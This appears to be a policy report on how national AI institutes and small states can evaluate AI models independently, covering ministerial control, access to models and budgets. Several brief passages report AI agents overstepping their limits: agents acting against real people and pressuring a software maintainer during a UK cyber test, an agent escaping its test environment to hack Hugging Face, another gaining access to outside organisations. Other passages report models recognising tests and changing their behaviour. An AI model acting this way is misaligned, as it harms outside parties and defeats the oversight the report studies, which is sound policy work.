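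A strong legal basis isn't enough to keep an office open. Both closed offices had their own acts, while Germany's office depends on a contract that expires every few years and the Dutch one on a decree that a minister could change. A government that wants to repeal an act has to explain why, and Denmark's did so in public for several months. But the Danish parties had settled the matter in the budget before that debate began, and the United States closed its office without repealing its act.

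How the money reaches an office looks more important. Each closed office had its own allocation, which politicians could delete in a single year's negotiations. The Dutch and Norwegian offices are each funded through a larger scientific body, which makes the money less conspicuous and gives that body a reason to object to a cut. Germany doesn't fit this pattern, since its parliament pays for the office directly. A multi-year contract may give similar protection, because ending it early would be awkward.

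Having few clients explains the American closure better than the Danish one. OTA worked for a small group of committee chairs, but the Danish office served parliament, government and the public. Perhaps it served so many people that no politician thought of it as theirs. In Germany, members from every parliamentary group choose the topics and approve the reports, so each group has some stake in the office. But OTA's board also included both parties, and it was still closed.

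Visible usefulness is the hardest factor to judge. Critics called OTA's reports late, and the Danish office thought it needed more publicity. But the Norwegian board is still open, even though Alf Holmelid thought key members of parliament were unaware of most of its topics. Being little known may not be enough to close an office, but it might leave one vulnerable during a budget crisis or a change of government.

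With three closures, any of these patterns could be a coincidence. Suppose that half of all offices have each of four features, that the features are unrelated to each other, and that none affects survival. The chance that three closed offices all have a particular feature, or all lack it, is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The chance that they match on at least one of the four, which could be mistaken for a common cause, is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. The real comparison is weaker still because the countries also differ in party systems, wealth and the strength of their universities, and because offices that nearly closed leave few records.

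A smaller state can still take some precautions that would make sense under several of these explanations. It could give its AI evaluator a budget for several years and let every party on the relevant committee propose tests. The evaluator could also publish a short list each year of the decisions its tests informed, such as a ministry's decision to recalibrate a hospital tool or not to buy a chatbot. The list would cost very little, and members of parliament could cite it to defend the evaluator when a finance minister needed ten million kroner for something else.

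## How far national AI institutes stand from ministries

Politicians closed the American and Danish technology assessment offices even though each had a founding act. Most national AI institutes have no such act. Governments have set them up quickly since 2023, usually inside a ministry or an agency that answers to one, and a minister can often change them just as quickly.

### Five questions about control

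The word "independent" in an institute's description reveals little about what a minister could do to it. The answers to five questions reveal much more, and anyone can look for them in laws, budgets and contracts:

1. Who can change the institute's remit?
2. Who appoints its head, and who can dismiss them?
3. Who sets its budget?
4. Who can block or delay a publication?
5. Who can abolish it?

Suppose a small country's institute finds that a new benefits chatbot gives wrong advice in one answer out of five, a month before the minister plans to launch it. A minister who controls publication can hold the report back. A minister without that control could still tell the institute to study only frontier models next year, let the director's contract run out, or cut the budget. The director knows this beforehand, so the minister may never need to use these powers.

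Elected politicians have to decide how much public money an institute gets, and they can reasonably set its broad priorities. Wählisch accepts that choices about acceptable risk are political, but argues that findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. The power to block a publication is probably the most dangerous of the five powers, because people outside may never learn that a minister used it, whereas they will usually notice a dismissal or a closure.

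### The forms governments have chosen

National AI institutes take several forms, which put different buffers between evaluators and ministers:

| Country | Institute | Where it sits | Main buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Directorate of the science and technology ministry | None beyond civil service rules |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Industry and science ministry | None beyond civil service rules |
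| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry and science ministry | Outside bodies run much of the research |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce | The agency's own management |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | The agency's own management |
| Korea | AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | The research institute's management |
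| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | A centre at Nanyang Technological University | The university employs the staff |
| France | INESIA | A group of existing public bodies | The members exist in their own right |
| Kenya | National AI institute | State-backed body | A permanent team and a multi-year mandate |
| Germany | AISI Deutschland | Two federal agencies, for now | The agencies' own management |

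The European Union takes part in the International Network through its AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission. Bitkom counts China among the countries with an institute, and Wählisch counts India, but neither country is in the network.

The British form is the simplest, because the AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal existence apart from it. The answer to all five questions is the department, its ministers or the finance ministry. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want the institute to help British testing companies win business. They note that this would take it beyond its remit as a security research body, and that widening the remit would need "a conscious political decision", but they don't suggest that it would need a new law.

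Even so, the British institute has published things that embarrassed it. Its staff discovered that its AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber test in July 2026. The institute disclosed this and admitted that it had not been actively monitoring the agents. This is good evidence that a ministry unit can be candid, but weaker evidence that it could publish something that embarrassed a minister, because the mistake was the institute's own. One agent had also pressured an outside software maintainer, so the incident might have become public anyway.

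Australia's institute is also part of a ministry. So is Canada's, but CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation, and the National Research Council run much of its research. A minister would probably find it harder to suppress a paper by a university researcher with a CIFAR grant than a report by the ministry's own staff. The institute's core team, which decides what to do with the results, doesn't have that protection.

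Japan and Korea house their AI institutes in technical bodies rather than directly in ministries. Japan's host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, is a separate legal entity with its own management, but the economy minister appoints its head and sets its medium-term goals, and several ministries help steer the institute. Korea's institute is part of ETRI, a large electronics research institute. A Korean AI law in force since January 2026 allows the science minister to operate a safety institute, which gives the institute a firmer legal basis but also puts the minister's control into law.

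Singapore designated an existing university centre as its institute in 2024. The university employs the staff, so a minister can't simply dismiss a researcher who reports something unwelcome. But the government could move the title and funding to another host, and the centre might then continue as an ordinary research group. A small country could copy this arrangement cheaply because a university already has offices, payroll staff and a library.

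France's national AI institute, INESIA, is not a separate legal entity. It coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory. Two government offices steer it, one under the prime minister and one under the economy ministry. If the government ended the arrangement, the member bodies would still exist and could keep their staff and test equipment. But INESIA has few people of its own to defend a joint finding that one of the two offices dislikes.

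The permanent team and multi-year mandate of Kenya's institute don't settle who may choose its head or hold back a report.

### Two renamings in 2025

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology minister, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which it ran jointly with the interior ministry.

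In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Wählisch, its new mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. CAISI also had to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. A smaller state that relies on CAISI's reports is therefore using an evaluator whose duties include opposing some of the rules that state might want to pass.

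Neither change needed a vote in the legislature, so in both countries a minister could redirect the institute. An institute whose remit was set by an act of parliament would have been harder to redirect, at least in public.

The practical damage is harder to establish. Ministers changed the purpose of both institutes, but both kept testing. The British one now has more than 250 employees, by Bitkom's count, and its website still features a study of how chatbots persuade people, a topic that goes beyond a narrow focus on security. The White House was expanding CAISI's testing of frontier models by 2026. Any harm would consist mainly of tests the institutes didn't run, and they rarely publish a list of those. If the British institute dropped a study of bias in 2025, for example, outsiders would find almost no trace of it.

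A remit fixed in law can also become outdated. An act written in 2023 might have left out risks that matter now, such as agents that act on the open internet. A small country could let the minister set priorities in a public letter each year, while the law gave the institute sole control over its methods and the wording of its findings. Changes like those of 2025 would then be public, and parliament could object to them.

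### Germany's unfinished institute

Germany is making these choices now. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to support the development of AI safety institutes, but it took two more years to found its own. In the meantime, outside groups proposed different designs. KIRA, which studies the risks and effects of AI, calls for an independent scientific institute set up as a company owned by the federal government in *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. Researchers from several German institutes and Oxford developed another concept. One of them, Kevin Baum, warns in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against simply adding another centre to a fragmented field.

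On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, decided to found an AI security institute. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, had made the matter urgent. According to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the institute would assess the risks of AI and examine laws for use in a crisis.

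The government began with a "nucleus" of staff from two existing agencies rather than waiting for a permanent organisation. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, covers safety more broadly. Pralle and colleagues write that the nucleus was reportedly working by early August. The official announcement followed on 31 August. The institute started work in Berlin without a ceremony or photo opportunity, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

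why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a summary of the announcement from a site that promotes the city, reports that the digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly. It is not a regulator, and it studies cyber risks and, increasingly, the loss of control over powerful systems.

The institute's remit has already widened. Pralle and colleagues read the June decision as mainly about cybersecurity. Twelve weeks later, the government announced that the institute would eventually cover more topics, assess the opportunities of AI as well as its risks, and pass security findings to companies and civil society. Each addition may be sensible, but an institute that has to report on opportunities can come under pressure to find them, especially when one of its founding ministries is responsible for modernising the state with digital technology.

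The choice of agencies creates a second problem. The Federal Network Agency is now the centre of Germany's enforcement of the European Union's AI Act, and the BSI has enforcement powers over information security. A developer that shares confidential details with the institute might worry that the Federal Network Agency would use them to ask the European Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute could give the two agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer. That would be easy for a separate institute, but under the present arrangement the staff who would have to withhold the details work for those two agencies.

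Control of the BSI is also divided. When the digital ministry was new, heise online's *Digital Minister wants to make Germany the "driving force of Europe"* reported that the interior minister would keep legal oversight of the agency, although the new ministry would be partly responsible for cybersecurity. Two ministers can check each other, which may give the staff some independence, but they can also both object to the same report.

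In July the German government could not yet describe the permanent legal form of its AI safety institute. In October it still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a Bundestag news item on a government answer.

### What a state-owned company would protect

KIRA, Bitkom, and Pralle and colleagues all favour a limited company (GmbH) owned solely by the German federal government. The model is SPRIND, a federal company that funds risky inventions and has had its own statute since 2023.

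The main argument concerns pay. German bodies that depend on federal money normally may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, and AI companies pay far more. Under its statute, SPRIND can decide for itself to make an exception when it has compelling reasons. It can therefore make a binding offer without first asking a ministry, which matters if a developer is likely to make the candidate an offer the same week.

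The second argument is that a federal agency generally has to spend its money in the year for which parliament approved it. SPRIND can carry 30% of its annual allocation into later years or move it between approved purposes. Under the same rule, an AI institute with a budget of €60 million, the lowest figure in the German debate, could keep €18 million for later years. If a developer delayed a model from November to February, the institute would still have the money to test it.

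These are good reasons, but they are about speed and staff. As sole owner, the government would appoint the company's director, could give instructions and would have extensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues present these powers as a way of keeping the company accountable to elected politicians, and they do serve that purpose. They also mean that a company with no special rules would hardly be further from ministers than an agency. The protection would have to come from a founding law or from the articles of association, the company's internal constitution:

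| Question | Company with no special rules | What a law or the articles could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the remit? | The government, by amending the articles | A purpose fixed in law, so that only parliament can change it |
| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | The government, normally at any time | A fixed term, with dismissal only for serious cause |
| Who sets the budget? | Parliament, usually each year | A right to carry money over, or a commitment for several years |
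| Who can block a publication? | The government, by instructing the director | A ban on instructions about methods, findings and publication |
| Who can abolish it? | The government, by dissolving the company | Closure only by an act of parliament |

SPRIND's exemptions on pay and spending come from its statute too. Pralle and colleagues stress that the legal form does not guarantee them, and they leave open whether a public agency could get similar freedoms. If it could, much of the argument for a company would no longer hold.

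Bitkom thinks a cabinet decision could create the company quickly, with a law added for the pay exemption and for access to classified material. A government in a hurry might stop after the cabinet decision. The institute would then be a company that still paid agency salaries, and the cabinet could reverse its decision without asking parliament.

Another part of Bitkom's plan would weaken the institute's position. Bitkom wants the government to release the money in stages, as the institute hires leading experts. This would prevent an expensive institute with mediocre staff, but someone has to judge whether the staff are good enough. If a ministry judges this, it can hold up the money without having to say why. An outside panel of scientists, some of them foreign, would be a safer judge.

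### The case for staying close

Some people think national AI institutes shouldn't aim for distance from ministries. An evaluator that works near ministers can see secret intelligence, get answers quickly and warn someone who can act. If it is distant, its reports may go unread in government, even if they are excellent.

Britain is the main evidence for this view. The prime minister at the time personally helped recruit the first senior researchers, and Bitkom reports that the institute assembled a team of leading specialists within eleven weeks. Other ministries now regularly ask it for advice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it attracts people even though it pays less than private companies. An institute without powerful political support would have struggled to do this.

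Access to secrets is the strongest part of the argument. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that only authorised government bodies may conduct some national security evaluations. A university team without security clearance could not test whether a model helps with a classified weapon design. The argument also applies to disputes between governments. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to hold back new models from the British institute, and access returned after 17 days. A university could hardly have taken up the matter with Washington on its own.

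Physical closeness to ministries also has some value. Several German states and cities wanted to host the institute, and Saarland offered to pay its rent for a time. The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute near the ministries it advises. Germany moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons.

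However, an institute can have all these benefits without a minister controlling what it publishes. Its evaluators can have security clearance, an office near the ministry and a monthly meeting with the minister's advisers while a law protects their reports. Even Bitkom, which wants Germany to follow the British institute as closely as possible, proposes a separate company instead of a directorate. It also wants a narrow remit, partly to protect the institute from political capture.

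A minister's attention can also fade. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who helped with recruitment, lost office in July 2024, and a minister in the next government renamed the institute seven months later. The institute kept its money and staff, but its priorities changed with the government.

The drawback of independence is that ministers and intelligence services may share less with an institute that can publish without their consent. The institute can reassure them by agreeing that the agency that supplied a secret decides whether to release it, while the institute decides whether to publish everything else. Some officials will still be cautious, so the institute will sometimes learn less than a ministry unit would. It would lose very little when testing hospital software or benefits chatbots, which rarely involve state secrets.

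### What small countries are building

Neither Bitkom nor Wählisch lists a Nordic or Baltic state, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Ireland or New Zealand among the countries that have set up institutes. None of these countries has its own seat in the International Network, and those in the European Union are represented only through the AI Office.

Some smaller states are building other kinds of AI body. In 2025 Norway's government announced AI Norway, a group within its digitalisation agency that promotes the use of AI and helps companies try out new systems under supervision. Ireland's government announced plans for a national AI office to coordinate enforcement of the AI Act. Either body could add a few testers cheaply, but one that promotes AI might prefer favourable results, and developers might be reluctant to share information with one that enforces the rules, as they could be with Germany's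 network agency.

A state-owned company would suit few of these countries, because it needs its own accounts, payroll and management, which is a lot for a team of eight to run. A university or research agency could host the team and supply all of this, as in Singapore. The government would then have to write the protections into a law or a long contract with the host, because the host alone can't provide them.

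Parliament could fix the institute's remit for five years and let a board with at least one foreign member choose the director. The minister would see each report two weeks before publication, which would leave time to prepare a response if, for example, the report found that the benefits chatbot got one answer in five wrong. The minister could ask the institute to remove secret details, but only in writing and with reasons. If the institute agreed, the published report would say that details had been removed. The minister could still propose a smaller budget the following year, but parliament would have read the report by then.

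## How an evaluator gets access to models

A law can stop a minister from blocking a report, but it can't give the evaluator a foreign company's model to test. There are six main ways to get access to one:

| Route | What the evaluator can test | Who can end the access | Can the evaluator publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid public interface | Released models, from the outside only | The developer or its government | Usually, within the terms of service |
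| Open-weight model on own hardware | The whole model, including its internals | Nobody, once the evaluator has a copy | Yes, unless the licence restricts it |
| Voluntary pre-release agreement | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | The developer or its government | As the agreement provides |
| Legal powers | Whatever the law covers | Lawmakers or courts | Within confidentiality rules |
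| Conditions in public purchasing | The product the government buys | The supplier, when the contract ends | If the contract allows it |
| Computing capacity in exchange for access | Whatever the deal names | The developer or its government | As the deal provides |

### What a paying customer can't see

Anyone who can pay can test a released model through the developer's public interface. This black-box access is enough for many of the tests a small country needs most. For example, a team can ask a model 300 questions about benefits without telling the developer about the test. The Uhura researchers also used public interfaces.

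But a customer can rarely tell why a model behaves as it does. If a model declines to look for flaws in the software that runs a water plant, it may lack the skill, it may have learned in training to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. SecureBio could trace GPT-6.2 Astra's missing safeguard to a single layer only because OpenAI supplied variants with different protections. A customer also often sees only a summary of the model's reasoning, and can't be sure that a model is the same as last month's model of the same name.

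An evaluator that has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can do much more. It can retrain the model on a few examples so that the model stops refusing requests, and then measure what the model can do. It can record the model's internal activity during a test and look for signs that the model has recognised the test. It can also keep an exact copy and repeat the test a year later. The AEF-1 standard treats access to internals as the ideal, and Britain's AI Security Institute needs weights for some of its own safety research.

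Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem of models that detect a test and adjust their behaviour. That may be too pessimistic, given early success with adjusting models' activations. But nobody can yet work out everything a model will do by inspecting its weights.

### Open-weight models as an early warning

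A country with no agreements can get full and permanent access by downloading an open-weight model. American security reviews are also less likely to delay these models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review process that the White House was finalising in August covered only closed models.

The drawback is that the most capable models are closed. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap in hacking skills in mid-2026 by testing two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It concluded that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

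The finding combines two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older. In the second, the models attempted a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro's gap on long attacks was more than seven months, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not among the best models at hacking even then.

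The matches are also approximate. A score near 50% on 70 tasks has a margin of about 12 points either way, though using the same tasks for every model makes comparisons between them more precise. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. The institute treats its network simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also thinks more effort would have raised the open models' scores slightly.

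Estimates that cover more than hacking vary more widely. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at 2.2 months on a general index of ability, while CAISI (2026), the American institute, puts it at about eight months. CAISI has an interest in finding a large American lead because its remit includes American competitiveness, but its different choice of tests could also explain its higher estimate. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

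For a small country, the main advantage of testing open-weight models is that attackers can download them too. A criminal group can remove a model's refusals and run it where no company monitors its use. The British institute had little trouble with safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after a few repeated attempts. A team that uses GLM-5.2 to attack an isolated copy of its water plants' software therefore learns what many attackers could now do.

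The gap also gives defenders a rough timetable. If a closed model shows a new hacking skill in January, a country could plan for downloadable models to have that skill between May and August. To do this, it needs someone able to test the closed model in January and willing to publish the result.

A country that tested only open-weight models would have missed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had seen. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made these jumps in April 2026. On the 32-step attack, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Open-weight models showed nothing comparable even in June, when GLM-5.2 came out and got only as far as Opus 4.5. The institute warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump. The gap between closed and open models is also measured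 between release dates, so it leaves out the time a developer has a model before releasing it.

The results also don't carry over to other subjects, so a lag of four to seven months in hacking can't be used to estimate the lag in biology. An open model's refusals are a poor guide to how a closed model's safeguards work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 close to the leading closed models in ability but far behind them in safety.

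### Who could examine Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but judged it too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to organisations it chose, most of them American. According to CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, the British institute was the only body outside America that could judge the model's safety.

The institute published its results within a week. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack, in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, and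 the model failed in a second simulation built around industrial equipment. CEPA describes the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could break into secure critical infrastructure, which is a stronger claim than the institute made.

About a month later, the institute tested a newer version, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An evaluator with access only in April would have given its government a reassuring result about industrial equipment, and that result would have been out of date by mid-May.

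Other governments had to ask for access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the situation in early June. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after talks, and had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Countries other than the United States and Britain had neither model. Smaller governments could read the British evaluation, but they couldn't test Mythos on their own systems.

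The European Union had to wait until September. On the 10th, a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5, a successor to the preview, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had already had Mythos 5 for three months.

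The week before, Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to American organisations. The Commission's announcement also mentioned access only for ENISA. A national evaluator in Ireland or Estonia could hope to learn from ENISA's results, but had no access to the model for its own tests.

### When another government controls the access

A developer's goodwill is no longer enough, because the American government is now involved in deciding who sees new models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to let American agencies examine certain models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order sets no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A foreign institute therefore can't tell whether it would qualify, or what it would have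 to change to do so.

The order described the process as voluntary. But later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a release. OpenAI executives said the promised voluntary process didn't exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

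Even Britain's access then proved unreliable. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without submitting it to the British institute, though the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

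On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this was policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

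The administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption was short, but new models were already on the market during that time. The institute could presumably test the public versions as a customer, but it could no longer find faults before anyone else used them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has no legal power to compel developers and would need legislation to get it. Such a law might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model in Britain. Britain has a large testing team and close intelligence ties to Washington, so a smaller country with a team of eight can't expect more dependable access than Britain has.

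### Laws that bind developers

The European Union has gone furthest in replacing voluntary cooperation with law. Article 55 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

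Three further articles let the European Commission, which works through its AI Office, check what developers do:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
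- Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes requests about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents,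 but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in these cases. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, which is a likely difficulty because OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. This focus on the market also limits access before release. The Act doesn't require developers to submit each new model for approval, and it has little power over a model that a company offers only to American organisations.

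An evaluator in a small member state can't use these powers itself, because they belong to the Commission. Its specialists could take part if the Commission appointed them as independent experts. They would then have to protect trade secrets, so they couldn't publish everything they found.

Korea's framework act on AI takes a milder approach. Article 30, as originally enacted, lets the science minister support voluntary testing and certification. Companies must try to get certified before they supply "high-impact" AI, for example in health care. The article gives evaluators no right to inspect a model, but it directs public bodies that want high-impact AI to give priority to certified products, so a company that skips certification may lose government customers.

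### Buying power and computing power

Any government can use purchasing in this way, even if it has no law on AI. Schwab and colleagues found that binding duties outside the European Union fall mainly on organisations that buy or deploy AI. A buyer can pass some of these duties on to its supplier through the contract.

Japan's Digital Agency first issued a guideline for ministries on buying and using generative AI in May 2025. It contains checklists for choosing a supplier and drafting the contract. It also tells each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer and to report projects that are likely to be high-risk to a central advisory board. The guideline binds officials rather than developers, but a company that wants the contract has to answer the officials' questions.

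A small country could go further when it buys its benefits chatbot. The contract could require the supplier to:

- give the national evaluator a test account with the same model and settings that the public will use;
- announce any change of model four weeks in advance;
- keep records of the chatbot's answers for inspection, with personal details removed;
- accept that the evaluator will publish the results.

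These terms would let the evaluator test the finished system, including the supplier's instructions and documents, which a public interface to the underlying model wouldn't show. The ministry has to insist on the terms before it signs, because threatening to leave will be much harder once thousands of people rely on the chatbot.

Purchasing rarely gives an evaluator access to the internals of a frontier model or to an unreleased model. The supplier is often a local company that is just another customer of the developer and lacks this access too. A contract worth two million euros a year is also unlikely to persuade a company the size of OpenAI to make an exception.

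A few small countries have more valuable things to offer, such as cheap electricity and space for data centres. Chatham House suggests that countries could offer energy, public data or preferential treatment to a developer that gives them access to its best models. In principle, a government with plenty of hydroelectric power could agree to host a developer's data centre only if the developer gives the government's evaluator access to models before release.

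Chatham House is sceptical of its own suggestion, because alignment with a superpower doesn't guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis, and it sees only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and defending against cyberattacks. As an example of what a partner country receives, it cites nationwide access to a chatbot in the United Arab Emirates, which helps users but doesn't let anyone test an unreleased model. A developer might also promise access that its government later asks it to withhold.

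Such a deal also creates a conflict of interest. If the evaluator finds a serious fault in the developer's model, its own government may worry about losing the data centre. A deal that names the evaluator, lists the models it will receive and gives it the final say on publication would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

### Goodwill or compulsion

Critics of voluntary access say that evaluators soften their findings so that developers will let them test the next model. Defenders reply that compulsion would end cooperation. A developer that helps willingly may lend engineers, supply versions without safeguards and share a model weeks before release, while one under legal orders may provide only the minimum its lawyers advise.

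The British record gives critics less support than they might expect. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. The article's author holds a Google policy fellowship, and the institute tests Google's models, but the account is consistent with what SecureBio achieved with GPT-6.2 Astra.

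However, privately telling a company about a fault it can fix is the easiest criticism to make. The published evaluation of Mythos isn't a hard test of candour either, because Anthropic was already saying how dangerous the model was. A better test would be a report that a developer wanted to suppress, such as one that found its safeguards inadequate just after the model's launch. It is also difficult to tell when an evaluator has softened a finding, since a softened sentence looks much like a cautious one.

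The European Union is the best test so far of whether legal compulsion ends cooperation. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public less than three weeks after the AI Office sent its first formal requests. The legal powers therefore didn't stop Anthropic from cooperating, at least in the first weeks, and they may have encouraged it. But the talks had begun months earlier, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" rather than the law. Britain, which had no such powers, got Mythos Preview in April, but it had an experienced testing team and close ties to Washington, so comparing it with the EU doesn't show how much the law mattered.

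Developers only partly decided who got access in 2026, although both sides assume the decision is theirs. Britain's access stopped in September, reportedly because of a request from the White House rather than a company's anger at a harsh finding. Softer evaluation reports would not have protected the institute from such a request.

A law can guarantee documents, incident reports and the right to test a model that is on sale, but it can't easily make a developer's engineers helpful, which takes goodwill. Countries in the European Union can have some legal rights and some voluntary cooperation. A small country outside the EU should accept voluntary access when a developer offers it, but shouldn't plan work that depends on it.

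The team of eight could do most of its work without such an offer. Purchasing contracts would let it test the triage tool and the benefits chatbot, and it could study open-weight models to learn what many attackers could do to the water plants. But it would need pre-release access to find out early whether a new model like Mythos could break into the plants. Without that access, the team would depend on what Britain, ENISA or the developer chose to reveal.

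## What independent evaluation costs and who pays

Even a country with good access to models has to keep paying people to test them. The budget limits how many tests they can run, and anyone who can cut off their funding has some influence over what they report.

### What existing bodies cost

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-funded evaluators in the world. Pralle and colleagues put its funding at £66 million a year, and most German proposals aim for a similar amount. CAISI, the American institute, will get about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

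Technology assessment offices usually cost less because they need little computing power. Even OTA, the large American office, received only $21.3 million in 1995, its highest budget before adjusting for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

| Body | Year | Annual budget | Budget per resident | Staff | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American OTA | 1995 | $21.3 million | 8 cents | Up to 143, plus contractors | Annual vote of Congress |
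| Danish Board of Technology | 2011 | 10.5 million kroner (€1.4 million) | €0.25 | – | Annual state budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | £66 million | 95p | Over 100 technical staff | Government settlement for four years |
| American CAISI | 2026 | About $10 million | 3 cents | – | Federal budget |
| German AI institute (proposals) | 2026 | €60–75 million | €0.72–0.90 | Not decided | Not decided |

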